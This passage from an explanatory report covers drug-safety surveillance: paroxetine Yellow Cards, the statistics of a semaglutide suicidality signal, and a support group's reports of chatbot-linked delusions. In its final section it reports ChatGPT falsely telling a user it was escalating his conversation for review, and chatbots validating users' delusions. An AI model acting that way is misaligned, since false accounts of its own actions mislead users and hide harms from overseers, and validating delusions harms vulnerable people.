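| Thoughts of violence or self-harm | 92 | 2 |

The emails and the Yellow Card reports were similar for events that a doctor would hear about anyway, but differed on private thoughts, which a doctor learns of only if the patient mentions them. The emails show that the Yellow Card count of two was far too low, but they can't show how common such thoughts were or whether depression would have caused them without the drug.

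### What the Yellow Cards already contained

Medawar and Herxheimer then persuaded the regulator to release anonymised summaries of its Yellow Cards on paroxetine from 1990 to 2002. Their paper, *A comparison of adverse drug reaction reports from professionals and users* (2003), reports that the cards had included the electric shocks but the coding had hidden them. Staff usually coded them as "paraesthesia", the medical term for tingling. They put six under injury and poisoning as "electric shock", as if the patients had received real ones. They also coded four other withdrawal reactions as travel sickness and one as heat stroke.

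The regulator had warned about paroxetine withdrawal in February 1993, based on 78 Yellow Cards. Its notice listed insomnia, tremor and confusion but not electric shock sensations, although the first 78 summaries included five reports of shocks, three each of insomnia and tremor, and two of confusion. The regulator later concluded that withdrawal reactions were generally rare and mild, but it had classified 20% of the reported reactions as mild, 60% as moderate and 20% as severe.

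For suicidal behaviour, the problem was that the system's "onset time" field counted the days from the first dose to the reaction. One man's death had an onset time of 181 days, which makes it look unrelated to any change in treatment, but according to the text of the report, he died four days after abruptly stopping the drug.

Medawar and Herxheimer read the full text of all 91 reports of suicidal thoughts or acts. They found 22 in which the problem began within a week of the first dose, 11 that followed a dose increase and 16 that came during withdrawal. These 49 reports were 54% of the total. The summaries also listed 35 non-accidental overdoses under a separate heading, so anyone simply counting reports of suicidal behaviour would have missed them.

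This pattern does not prove that dose changes made people suicidal. Doctors start antidepressants, and raise the dose, when patients are getting worse, and depression can return after treatment ends. As with RotaShield, doctors may also be more likely to report an event that happens a few days after a prescription. The pattern was still a signal worth investigating, but the regulator could not see it in coded data that recorded only the time since the first dose.

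### How Britain came to accept patients' reports

In 1983 Britain considered letting patients report drug reactions directly, but decided against it and advised them to tell their doctors instead. Twenty years later the regulator still refused direct reports because it considered a medical interpretation of the reaction vital. Medawar and Herxheimer argued that information was being lost in this interpretation.

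*Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2011), by Avery, Anderson and colleagues, describes how Britain opened reporting to patients in stages. In 2003 patients could report through the telephone helpline NHS Direct, but few did. An official review supported direct reporting in 2004, and the MHRA put a trial form online in January 2005. By September the agency had received more than 650 patient reports. It found them useful and opened the scheme nationally that autumn.

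Avery and colleagues compared all the reports that patients and health professionals submitted over the next two years. The figures on emotional effects come from a smaller sample of 409 reports.

| | Patients | Health professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 5,180 | 20,949 |
| Median words describing the reaction | 45 | 15 |
| Reports with a serious reaction | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Reports of a reaction that led to hospital care | 12.9% | 18.8% |
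| Reports that mention emotional effects | 34% | 7% |
| Median days from reaction to report | 104 | 28 |

Patients therefore did not flood the system with trivial complaints. They were slower to report, although more than 60% of their reports lacked the dates needed to calculate the delay. The two groups also reported different things, with only about one in ten drug-reaction pairs coming from both. Some of the most striking patient accounts involved drugs that act on the brain, and described panic, confusion, suicidal thoughts and, again, electric shock sensations.

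Avery and colleagues tested whether patients' reports helped to detect new harms by running signal-detection software on the professionals' reports with and without the patients' reports. Combining the two sets produced 508 statistical signals that neither had produced alone, but removed 186 that the professionals' reports had produced. A signal can vanish because the added reports change the basis for comparison. If patients report headaches with many medicines, a cluster of doctors' reports of headache with one medicine no longer stands out.

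Combining the reports pointed to 47 serious reactions that were missing from the official product information, but lost 8 that only the professionals' reports had picked up. These were statistical results, not confirmed side effects. Avery and colleagues left it to future research to establish whether patients' reports had led to any regulatory action. Few people were using the scheme, and only 8.5% of 2,028 adults surveyed in 2009 had heard of it.

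### Telling the two surges apart

Other features distinguish the two cases better than the number of reports or the sincerity of the people who sent them, neither of which differs enough to tell the cases apart. Tatley noted that Eltroxin patients described their symptoms in their own words rather than in stock phrases from the news, and concluded that "a real issue is apparent". But people can describe a real headache vividly and still be wrong about its cause.

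| Feature | Eltroxin | Seroxat | When investigators could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts from before the publicity | About 40 reports | 862 website messages; 78 Yellow Cards by 1993 | Immediately |
| Type of symptom | Mostly common complaints, such as tiredness and headache | Electric shocks in the head | Immediately |
| Timing | No onset time in 56% of reports | After missed doses, dose changes or stopping | On reading the full reports |
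| Reports that followed local coverage | Yes | Not studied | July 2008 for Eltroxin |
| Reports after the publicity faded | Almost none | Not studied | Only afterwards |

Accounts from before the publicity were probably the best guide, because it cannot have influenced them. When Panorama went on air, the regulator already had years of Yellow Cards on paroxetine withdrawal, and anyone could read the website. The early Eltroxin reports justified Medsafe's investigation of the tablets but gave little support for the hundreds of reports that followed. Medsafe could have learned more by asking for a blood test with each report from the start.

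Investigators could use dates in the same way for chatbots, by searching dated forum posts and chat logs for accounts of delusions that users or their families wrote before "AI psychosis" became a news story. Like a blood test, a chat log would help only if the reporting form included a request for it and the user agreed to share it.

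## Semaglutide and suicidal thoughts: a signal that did not hold up

Medsafe could read its Eltroxin reports one by one, but VigiBase holds tens of millions, so the first search for a new harm has to be statistical. In 2023 such a search linked semaglutide to suicidal thoughts. Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. Doctors prescribe it for type 2 diabetes as Ozempic and for weight loss as Wegovy.

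The concern began in Iceland, where the medicines agency had reports of suicidal thoughts and self-injury in people taking semaglutide or liraglutide, an older drug of the same type. The European Medicines Agency began a review in the first week of July 2023. It was analysing about 150 reports when it announced the review on 11 July (EMA, 2023).

The 150 reports mean little on their own. EMA estimated that patients had used the two drugs for more than 20 million patient-years. A later FDA study, described in the Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* (2026), found 1.22 episodes of intentional self-harm per 1,000 people a year among Americans taking a different type of diabetes drug. At that rate, 20 million patient-years would include about 24,000 episodes even if semaglutide and liraglutide had no effect. The 150 reports are less than 1%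 of that number. The CDC's method for RotaShield, comparing reports with the background rate, did not work here because nearly all the cases were missing from the reports.

Disproportionality analysis compares reports only with other reports. This is its main weakness, but it also means that analysts don't need to know how many people took a drug or how many cases went unreported.

### From four counts to a ratio

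In *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024) searched VigiBase on 30 August 2023. Of its 36,172,078 reports, 77,266 mentioned suicidal ideation. There were 30,527 reports about semaglutide, 94 of which mentioned suicidal ideation. Subtraction gives the other cells of a two-by-two table.

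| | Suicidal ideation | No suicidal ideation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | 94 (a) | 30,433 (b) | 30,527 |
| All other drugs | 77,172 (c) | 36,064,379 (d) | 36,141,551 |
| All drugs | 77,266 | 36,094,812 | 36,172,078 |

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which is the share of one drug's reports that mention the harm, divided by the share of the other drugs' reports that mention it.

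- Semaglutide: 94/30,527 ≈ 30.8 per 10,000 reports.
- All other drugs: 77,172/36,141,551 ≈ 21.4 per 10,000 reports.
- PRR: 30.8/21.4 ≈ 1.44.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (94/30,433) / (77,172/36,064,379) ≈ 1.44

The PRR and ROR are nearly equal here because so few reports mention suicidal ideation. They would differ more for a harm such as nausea, which a large share of semaglutide reports mention.

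The confidence interval comes from the logarithm of the ROR:

standard error = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) ≈ 0.103

95% confidence interval = e^(ln 1.44 ± 1.96 × 0.103) ≈ 1.18 to 1.77

The term 1/94 makes up more than 99% of the sum under the square root. The 36 million other reports therefore barely narrow the interval, and only more reports of suicidal ideation with semaglutide could narrow it much.

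The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports that semaglutide would have if suicidal ideation were as common in its reports as in the whole database:

expected = (30,527 × 77,266) / 36,172,078 ≈ 65.2

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(94.5/65.7) ≈ 0.52

An IC of 0 means that the observed count equals the expected count, and an IC of 1 means that it is about twice the expected count. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* gives standard approximations for the limits of the interval. The lower limit is IC − 3.3(O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(O + 0.5)^(−3/2), where O is the observed count. Here it is 0.18.

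| Measure | Calculated from the table | Published by Schoretsanitis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 1.44 | Not given |
| ROR | 1.44 (1.18 to 1.77) | 1.45 (1.18 to 1.77) |
| IC | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.53 (0.19 to 0.78) |

The tiny differences probably come from rounding or slightly different totals. Whichever measure is used, the finding is about 29 more reports than expected worldwide over more than a decade.

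### When a ratio counts as a signal

Cutroneo and colleagues list the usual thresholds. The last one in the table is for the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), a measure the FDA uses.

| Measure | Usual threshold | Semaglutide and suicidal ideation |
|---|---|---|
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, at least 3 reports | Passes (1.18) |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | Passes (0.18) |
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-square at least 4 and at least 3 reports | Fails (1.44, although chi-square is about 12) |
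| EBGM | Lower 90% limit of at least 2 | Would fail, since the ratio itself is below 2 |

An analyst who used the PRR would therefore have found nothing to follow up. The ROR and IC thresholds require only that the excess is unlikely to be chance, while the other two also require it to be large. Both approaches are reasonable, since stricter thresholds give reviewers fewer false leads but miss more real harms.

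Chance is a poor explanation for the semaglutide result. If there were no association, a ratio this far from 1 would occur about 4 times in 10,000. Schoretsanitis and colleagues tested 15 pairings of a drug with a specific suicidal or self-injurious event, and only this one produced a signal, but a chance result this extreme would be unlikely even across 15 tests. However, the confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for who reports, why they report or what other illnesses the patients have.

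Chance is a bigger problem for rare pairings. A database with thousands of drugs and thousands of reactions contains millions of possible pairs, and most have an expected count far below one, so a single report can produce a very large ratio. Bayesian measures deal with this by pulling the ratio towards 1 when there is little data, which is called shrinkage. The IC does this by adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts.

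| Observed reports | Expected reports | Ratio without shrinkage | Ratio with shrinkage | IC (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 2.7 | 1.4 (−2.3) |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 18.3 | 4.2 (3.9) |

Both of these made-up pairs have twenty times the expected number of reports, but after shrinkage only the second passes the threshold.

The EBGM works on the same principle but uses the database to set how strongly to shrink the ratios. The software estimates how the observed-to-expected ratios vary across all the pairs, then combines that pattern with each pair's count. The ratio for a pair with one report ends up close to the typical ratio, while the ratio for a pair with hundreds of reports hardly changes. The score is a geometric mean of the values that remain plausible for that pair, according to the documentation for openEBGM, a program that calculates the EBGM.

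Shrinkage lowered the IC for semaglutide only from 0.53 to 0.52, because it mainly affects results based on few reports, and this one had 94. Shrinkage cannot correct a bias that affects many reports at once.

### Why an ROR of 0.10 does not mean protection

The same VigiBase data included 71,522 reports of completed suicide for all drugs, so the expected number for semaglutide was about 60. There were 6, which gives an ROR of 0.10 (0.04 to 0.22). This ROR cannot be read as a measure of risk, because it would then mean that semaglutide prevents about nine in ten suicides.

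Ueda, Söderling and colleagues (2024), in *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use and Risk of Suicide Death*, followed nearly 300,000 people in Sweden and Denmark who had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, another diabetes medicine. The suicide rate was 1.25 times as high with GLP-1 drugs as with SGLT2 inhibitors (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.88). That interval is consistent with no difference or a modest increase, but it rules out anything like a 90% reduction.

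The low ROR probably reflects who reports and what they suspect. Patients and other consumers sent almost half of the 107 reports of suicidal or self-injurious events with semaglutide, and patients who die by suicide cannot report it themselves. Their doctors may not suspect a diabetes drug. Reports on antidepressants and painkillers probably include many suicides by overdose, which raise the expected number for every other drug. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that a lower-than-expected count may simply mean that more cases went unreported.

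An ROR also depends on the drug's other reports. If publicity about nausea had brought in another 30,000 reports on semaglutide, none of them about suicidal thoughts, the ROR would have fallen from 1.44 to 0.73, even though the 94 reports of suicidal thoughts were unchanged. This is a concern for semaglutide because its most common side effects are in the gut. In European data from 2021 to 2025, digestive complaints made up 35% of the adverse events reported with the drug (Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*).

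Another drug's reports can also hide a signal. This is called masking, and it happens when one product in the comparison group has so many reports of a harm that it raises the expected number for everything else. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* (Seijas-Amigo, Salgado-Barreira and colleagues, 2026) compared Wegovy with four other weight-loss drugs in American FAERS reports and found an ROR for suicidal ideation of 1.39 (0.99 to 1.94), just short of a signal. But 73 of the 163 reports of suicidal ideation in the comparison group came from one product, naltrexone/bupropion, which contains an antidepressant. Recalculating from the paper's numbers without that product gives an ROR of about 2.1 (1.5 to 3.1), which would count as a signal.

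That second figure is not necessarily better, because most of the remaining comparison reports concern tirzepatide, a newer drug with only 32 reports of suicidal ideation among more than 23,000. The result now depends heavily on how people report on tirzepatide.

The usual test for masking is to remove or replace the dominant product and rerun the analysis. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate supplied 51% of the reports in a comparison among ADHD drugs. The researchers then compared methylphenidate with all other reports on children and still found no strong signal, so masking did not explain the lack of one. Serious masking is apparently uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. A small database with one dominant product, as a database for chatbots might be, would be more vulnerable to it.

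### Compared with whom?

Many people who take semaglutide have obesity or diabetes, and both often occur with depression. If such people have more suicidal thoughts whatever they take, semaglutide will look dangerous when its users are compared with people who take antibiotics or blood pressure tablets. This is called confounding by indication, because the reason for the prescription, rather than the drug, raises the risk.

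The British study *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and risk of suicidality* (Shapiro, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. It followed people with type 2 diabetes who started either a GLP-1 drug or a DPP-4 inhibitor, another diabetes medicine. Suicidal thoughts, self-harm or suicide occurred at a rate of 3.9 per 1,000 people a year with the GLP-1 drugs and 1.8 with the DPP-4 inhibitors. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in two groups, was 2.08 (1.83 to 2.36) before adjusting for differences between the groups and 1.02 (0.85 to 1.23) after. Those differences accounted for nearly all of the apparent doubling in risk, even though everyone in the study had the same disease.

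Analysts of reporting data try to reduce the problem by using an active comparator, another drug that doctors prescribe for the same condition. Schoretsanitis and colleagues tried three such drugs, and researchers using other databases chose different ones.

| Comparison for semaglutide | Database | ROR |
|---|---|---|
| All other drugs | VigiBase | 1.45 (1.18 to 1.77) |
| Metformin (diabetes) | VigiBase | 3.86 (2.91 to 5.12) |
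| Orlistat (obesity) | VigiBase | 4.24 (2.69 to 6.69) |
| Dapagliflozin (diabetes) | VigiBase | 5.56 (3.23 to 9.60) |
| Four other obesity drugs | FAERS | 1.39 (0.99 to 1.94) |
| Tirzepatide (diabetes and obesity) | EudraVigilance, EMA's database | 2.69 (1.91 to 3.83) |

The first five rows concern suicidal ideation. The last also includes suicide and self-injury, and covers only people treated for their weight.

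The ratios range from 1.4 to 5.6, mostly because the comparison drugs differ. An ROR of 5.56 implies that only about 6 in every 10,000 reports for dapagliflozin, a diabetes tablet, mention suicidal ideation, compared with 21 for all other drugs. The rate for all other drugs is much higher because VigiBase includes psychiatric drugs, whose users often have suicidal thoughts, and this lowers semaglutide's ratio.

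The gap is even wider for completed suicide with liraglutide. Schoretsanitis and colleagues calculated an ROR of 0.18, while Seijas-Amigo and colleagues calculated 18.11, about a hundred times higher. The first group compared 19 suicides with an entire database that contains many overdoses, and the second compared 14 suicides with only 6 among the four other obesity drugs. Anyone who quoted one of these numbers without its comparator could make liraglutide look either protective or deadly.

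Schoretsanitis and colleagues thought the high ratios against diabetes and obesity drugs made confounding by indication less likely. This is only partly convincing. Metformin and dapagliflozin are poor comparators for people without diabetes, and of the 107 people with suicidal or self-injurious events on semaglutide, 26 were taking it for diabetes, 28 for their weight and 34 possibly for an unapproved use. All three comparators were also outside the EMA's review, so publicity about the review would have increased reports for semaglutide but not for them.

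When Schoretsanitis and colleagues excluded reports that also listed an antidepressant, the ROR fell to 1.28 (1.03 to 1.60) and the lower limit of the IC fell to −0.10, so the result met the ROR threshold but not the IC threshold. They suggested that semaglutide might be riskier for people with depression or anxiety. People taking antidepressants were usually already unwell, so it's equally possible that they would have had suicidal thoughts anyway, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

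### Testing for stimulated reporting

Schoretsanitis and colleagues' data ended eight weeks after the European review began and seven weeks after the EMA announced it, so news coverage had time to prompt reports, as it did with thyroxine in New Zealand. The researchers did not repeat the analysis without the reports from July and August 2023. The share of semaglutide reports that included suicidal or self-injurious reactions rose from zero in 2017 to 0.8% in 2023. The researchers suggested that wider use for obesity and growing clinical experience might explain the rise in numbers.

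If 14 of the 94 reports had been missing, the lower limit of the ROR would have fallen below 1 and the signal would have disappeared. Two extra reports a week worldwide, over the seven weeks after the announcement, would account for those 14. It is unknown how many of the 94 arrived in those weeks.

A study of a different psychiatric harm shows how to investigate this. In *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026) compared how often FAERS reports on semaglutide and two active comparators mentioned panic attacks in 2018–2022 and in 2023–2024. One comparator, dulaglutide, is another GLP-1 drug, so it might share any effect of the class. The other, empagliflozin, treats diabetes in a different way.

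| Drug | Panic attacks per 10,000 reports, 2018–2022 | 2023–2024 | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | 6.7 | 42.0 | 6.31 (3.26 to 12.20) |
| Dulaglutide | 3.7 | 10.9 | 2.95 (1.39 to 6.23) |
| Empagliflozin | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.65 (0.18 to 2.35) |
| All other drugs | 14.3 | 12.9 | Not given |

A drug's effect on the body should not change sixfold from one period to the next. If people had become more willing to report panic attacks, the figures for empagliflozin and all other drugs should have risen too, but they fell slightly. The smaller rise for dulaglutide fits what Cutroneo and colleagues call a ripple effect, in which alarm about one drug increases reports about related drugs. The EMA had extended its review to dulaglutide by 11 July 2023.

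The second part of the test is to recalculate the ROR using only reports from before the warning. Melamed and colleagues set the cut-off at 1 July 2023. They also adjusted for age, sex and whether the patient was taking the drug for diabetes or weight.

| Comparator | Period | Crude ROR | Adjusted ROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dulaglutide | 2018–2024 | 5.08 (3.32 to 7.78) | 2.82 (1.74 to 4.56) |
| Dulaglutide | Before July 2023 | 2.24 (1.23 to 4.07) | 1.38 (0.69 to 2.75) |
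| Empagliflozin | 2018–2024 | 5.12 (2.86 to 9.17) | 2.75 (1.41 to 5.36) |
| Empagliflozin | Before July 2023 | 2.15 (1.00 to 4.58) | 1.14 (0.48 to 2.68) |

Applying both corrections reduces the crude ratio from 5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Either correction alone leaves it above 2, so an analyst who adjusted for age and indication but not for date would still have reported a signal.

The test does not rule out an effect of the drug. Before July 2023 the intervals extend to about 2.7, so semaglutide reports could have mentioned panic attacks nearly three times as often as dulaglutide reports for reasons other than publicity. There were few cases in that period (the proportions for 2018–2022 imply only about ten semaglutide reports of panic attacks), so even a real association could easily have missed statistical significance.

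The timing also doesn't fit the July announcement perfectly, because the rise began before the review did. Panic attacks appeared in 6.7 per 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 but in 10.8 per 10,000 for the whole period from 2018 to the end of June 2023, so the rate in the first half of 2023 must have been higher than 10.8. Semaglutide was already famous by then, and more people were taking it to lose weight, so general publicity or a change in the kind of patient could explain the rise.

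The adjustment for the kind of patient was weak because fewer than half of the reports on each drug gave diabetes or weight as the reason for treatment, and about half of the semaglutide reports lacked an age. Weight was the recorded reason in 12.3% of semaglutide reports but only 0.4% of dulaglutide reports and 0.1% of empagliflozin reports, so there were almost no patients to compare with those taking semaglutide for weight loss. Melamed and colleagues therefore say that the pattern suggests stimulated reporting but does not prove it. A before-and-after test can show, at most, that a signal depends on reports made after the publicity. Proving that the harm is absent requires another kind of data.

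### What trials and insurance records showed

In the first trials of liraglutide for weight loss, 9 of 3,384 people taking the drug reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 of 1,941 on placebo. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time. The first trials of semaglutide for obesity found no suicidal ideation with the drug. VigiBase showed the opposite pattern, with a signal for semaglutide and none for liraglutide. If either source had reflected a real effect of GLP-1 drugs, the two would probably have agreed better.

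According to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee* (2024), the agency's safety committee asked the manufacturers for more data and considered two studies of electronic health records. In April 2024, it concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link and that the product information needed no change.

The American review took longer. A preliminary assessment in January 2024 found no link, but each trial had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. The FDA (2026) therefore pooled data from 91 placebo-controlled trials, which had 107,910 participants in total, of whom 60,338 had taken a GLP-1 drug. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and none in anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis.

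Randomisation makes such a comparison much stronger than any ROR. Chance decides who receives the drug, so depressed people should be equally common in both groups, and investigators question both groups in the same way. News stories cannot prompt extra reports from one group if nobody knows who is taking the drug. In practice some participants will guess from their nausea or weight loss, but the trial compares them with other participants rather than with the public.

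However, the main semaglutide trials in obesity excluded people with recent major depression, severe psychiatric disorders or a past suicide attempt. These are the people one would worry about most, and the signal in VigiBase weakened when the analysis excluded antidepressant users.

To study ordinary patients, the FDA used Sentinel, its active surveillance system. Sentinel searches the insurance claims of millions of Americans, which record diagnoses and the drugs that pharmacies dispense. The FDA sends the same analysis program to all the insurers and health systems that hold these claims, and they run it on their own records, so the claims stay with them.

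In *Association of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists with Intentional Self-Harm*, Kuzucan, Tran and colleagues began with adults who had type 2 diabetes and had just started a GLP-1 drug, an SGLT2 inhibitor or a DPP-4 inhibitor. Each person had to have been in a health plan for at least 183 days, which gave the investigators a record of earlier illness.

People who feel worse on a drug tend to stop taking it, so a study of long-term users would miss them and make the drug look safer than it is. Starting with new users avoids this. The active comparators made the groups more alike, because everyone had reached the point of needing a new diabetes medicine.

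The investigators then weighted the groups to make them more alike. They used a statistical model to estimate each person's chance of receiving each drug from their records, and gave more weight to people who had received a drug that was unlikely for someone like them. For example, if depressed patients rarely got an SGLT2 inhibitor, the few who did would count for more, making depression about as common in that group as in the others. This method balances only what the records contain, so it cannot correct for loneliness or for despair that a patient never mentioned to a doctor.

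The main analysis compared 1,161,983 people who started a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 who started an SGLT2 inhibitor. The Sentinel Initiative reports the adjusted results.

| Drug type | Intentional self-harm per 1,000 people a year | Hazard ratio for GLP-1 drugs against this type |
|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 drugs | 1.13 | – |
| SGLT2 inhibitors | 1.22 | 0.93 (0.81 to 1.08) |
| DPP-4 inhibitors | 1.37 | 0.94 (0.82 to 1.07) |

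These rates have a known denominator, so they also show how large a risk the study could have missed. With a rate of 1.22 per 1,000, an upper limit of 1.08 allows about one extra episode of self-harm per 10,000 users a year. An increase that small would be hard for any study to detect, but among millions of users it would still mean hundreds of extra episodes a year.

The VigiBase signal was for suicidal thoughts, but the FDA's Sentinel study counted intentional self-harm, because many suicidal thoughts never lead to an insurance claim. Its formal comparison included only people with diabetes. The FDA also counted self-harm among people with obesity and no diabetes who took GLP-1 drugs or other weight-loss medicines, without formally comparing the two groups. Shapiro and colleagues' British study did cover suicidal thoughts and found no increase, but its patients also had diabetes.

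On 13 January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from Wegovy, Saxenda (liraglutide) and Zepbound (tirzepatide). Each of these weight-loss products had carried the warning since approval because of experience with older weight-loss drugs, not because of the 2023 reports. The diabetes versions of the same medicines never carried it.

The evidence is good enough to reject a large risk. A small risk is still possible for people with a history of serious depression who take semaglutide to lose weight, because the trials mostly excluded them and the Sentinel comparison did not include people without diabetes. It took two and a half years to reach this conclusion, even though semaglutide had more trial data than almost any other product.

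No set of chatbot trials is comparable to the 91 trials. Drug companies test their products against placebo on thousands of people, with staff who record every adverse event. The chatbot trial that Diel and colleagues cite had only 981 participants, and there is no obvious placebo for a conversation.

Chatbots also have no equivalent of Sentinel. A pharmacy claim shows who started a drug and when, but using a chatbot generates no such record in insurance data. Chatbot companies have records of who uses their products and for how long, and health systems have records of who becomes ill, but linking the two would require users' consent or the kind of legal basis that drug regulators already have for prescriptions.

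Finding an active comparator would be harder still. Without one, researchers would have to compare users with non-users, and the semaglutide studies show why that is risky. Melamed and colleagues describe one study in which people with obesity who took semaglutide had 2.36 times as many new anxiety diagnoses as untreated people with obesity. In another study, of people with diabetes, those who took semaglutide had 0.92 times as many as those who took sitagliptin, a DPP-4 inhibitor. The two studies had different kinds of patients, but untreated people may also see doctors less often and so have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

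## The Human Line Project: harm reports from chatbot users and families

A web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group in Quebec, is the nearest equivalent for chatbots to VAERS or the Yellow Card scheme. Etienne Brisson, a business coach, founded the group in March 2025 while a relative was in a psychiatric hospital. The relative was convinced that his version of ChatGPT was sentient. Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, reports that Brisson wrote one questionnaire for affected users and another for their friends and relatives. He sent them to more than 100 people who had posted about such experiences, mostly on Reddit. Ten people replied in the first week, and six of them described a hospital stay or a death.

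By November 2025 the group had about 15 employees and volunteers and had documented more than 240 cases. Brisson and a colleague had funded the group with $65,000 of their savings. It runs an online support community, refers people to counsellors, lawyers and journalists, and campaigns for courts and governments to make companies change their chatbots. Its reports may be true, but people who are content with their chatbot have little reason to contact it.

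Volunteers gather many of the reports by searching Reddit and other forums for accounts of harm and sending a questionnaire to the people who posted them. These reports are not strictly spontaneous, and their number depends partly on how hard the volunteers search. Publicity brings in other people. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered mathematics that could break encryption. He told his story to The New York Times. A man called James, who had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, recognised himself in the article and contacted the group, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). James was already deluded when he read the article, so the publicity revealed a harm that had already happened.

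Brooks had also tried to report his experience to OpenAI by telling ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes this and other false promises in the transcript. A user who believed ChatGPT's reply would have no reason to report the harm anywhere else.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) says that hundreds of people who blame chatbots for suicides, delusions or dependency have contacted the lawyer Meetali Jain. Adding them to the Human Line Project's total would count some people twice, because the group refers people to her. The same case can also appear in several sources. Brooks appears in newspaper stories, a lawsuit against OpenAI and Adler's analysis, and he closely resembles a man in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review whose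 chatbot conversations began with his son's school assignment.

### What 185 reports describe

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed the 237 responses that the Human Line Project received through its website between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. Of these, 137 were first-hand and 100 were second-hand, mostly from relatives and partners. After removing duplicates, non-responses and reports with too little detail, the researchers had 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand reports.

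| Feature | First-hand | Second-hand | All 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT | 57.9% | 78.9% | 68.1% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 55.1% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 40.5% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | 30.8% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 56.8% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | 32.4% |

Reporters described delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those they wrote that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The researchers had no chat logs to check these accounts. Relatives may never have seen the conversations, so chatbots could have validated beliefs in more than half of these cases. Four second-hand reports described a death by suicide.

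Even as a share of reports, the overall figure of 32.4% for an earlier psychiatric diagnosis is too low, because the form for second-hand reports had no question about it. Among people who reported for themselves, more than half had a diagnosis, so many of the cases could involve a pre-existing illness.

Brisson co-authored the study and declares no payment linked to his role as the group's chief executive. Co-authors Hamilton Morrin and Thomas Pollak declare funding from OpenAI for unrelated mental health research. Researchers at King's College London coded the reports independently of the group, and OpenAI had no role in the study.

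### Deciding what counts as a delusion

Two raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third settled their disagreements. Raters marked each feature as "present", "possibly mentioned", "not mentioned" or "explicitly absent". The pairs of raters agreed about delusions in 70.8% of the 185 reports.

Two raters who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

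kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa for delusions was 0.52, so the raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. That kappa implies chance agreement of about 39%, since (0.708 − 0.39)/(1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.52.

Agreement was much higher on concrete events. Kappa was 1.00 for death by suicide and 0.74 for hospital admission, but only 0.35 for whether the report described the onset of a new mental illness.

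Belief in AI consciousness shows why the raters needed a case definition. It was the most common theme among the 102 delusional reports, but ten other reports mentioned it without a clear delusion. Whether a chatbot might be conscious is debatable, but someone who empties a bank account to rescue one is probably ill. A definition could require that the person was certain and stayed certain when others offered contrary evidence. But Morrin and colleagues note that the accounts were brief and did not always describe how certain the person was or how they responded to such evidence, so the form would have to collect those facts for a definition to work.

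### Harms that stop people from reporting them

Loss of insight means that people cannot recognise their beliefs as false or as symptoms of an illness. Second-hand reports described it 37.9 percentage points more often than first-hand ones. A person who still believes that ChatGPT has chosen him to save the world sees no harm to report, and may think everyone else is wrong. Brooks told Harrison Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, that he receives as many emails from people insisting that his discoveries were real as from people who recognise their own delusions in his story.

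People who have a crisis while using a chatbot usually report it only after they have recovered and something prompts them to. The Pulitzer Center describes a man named Jim who had a crisis while talking to the chatbot Grok. He learned of the support group months later, after he had recovered, from a headline on his phone.

A made-up example shows how much this could distort the reports. Suppose 100 people become deluded and 60 of them lose insight. If 10% of those with insight report the harm, but only 1% of those without it do, the system would receive, on average, 4 reports from people with insight and 0.6 from people without. People without insight would make up 60% of cases but only 13% of first-hand reports.

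Relatives can fill some of this gap, but isolation was the most common consequence in the 185 reports. A person who has cut off friends and family may have nobody left to notice. This kind of system probably misses people who live alone and never regain insight more than any other group.

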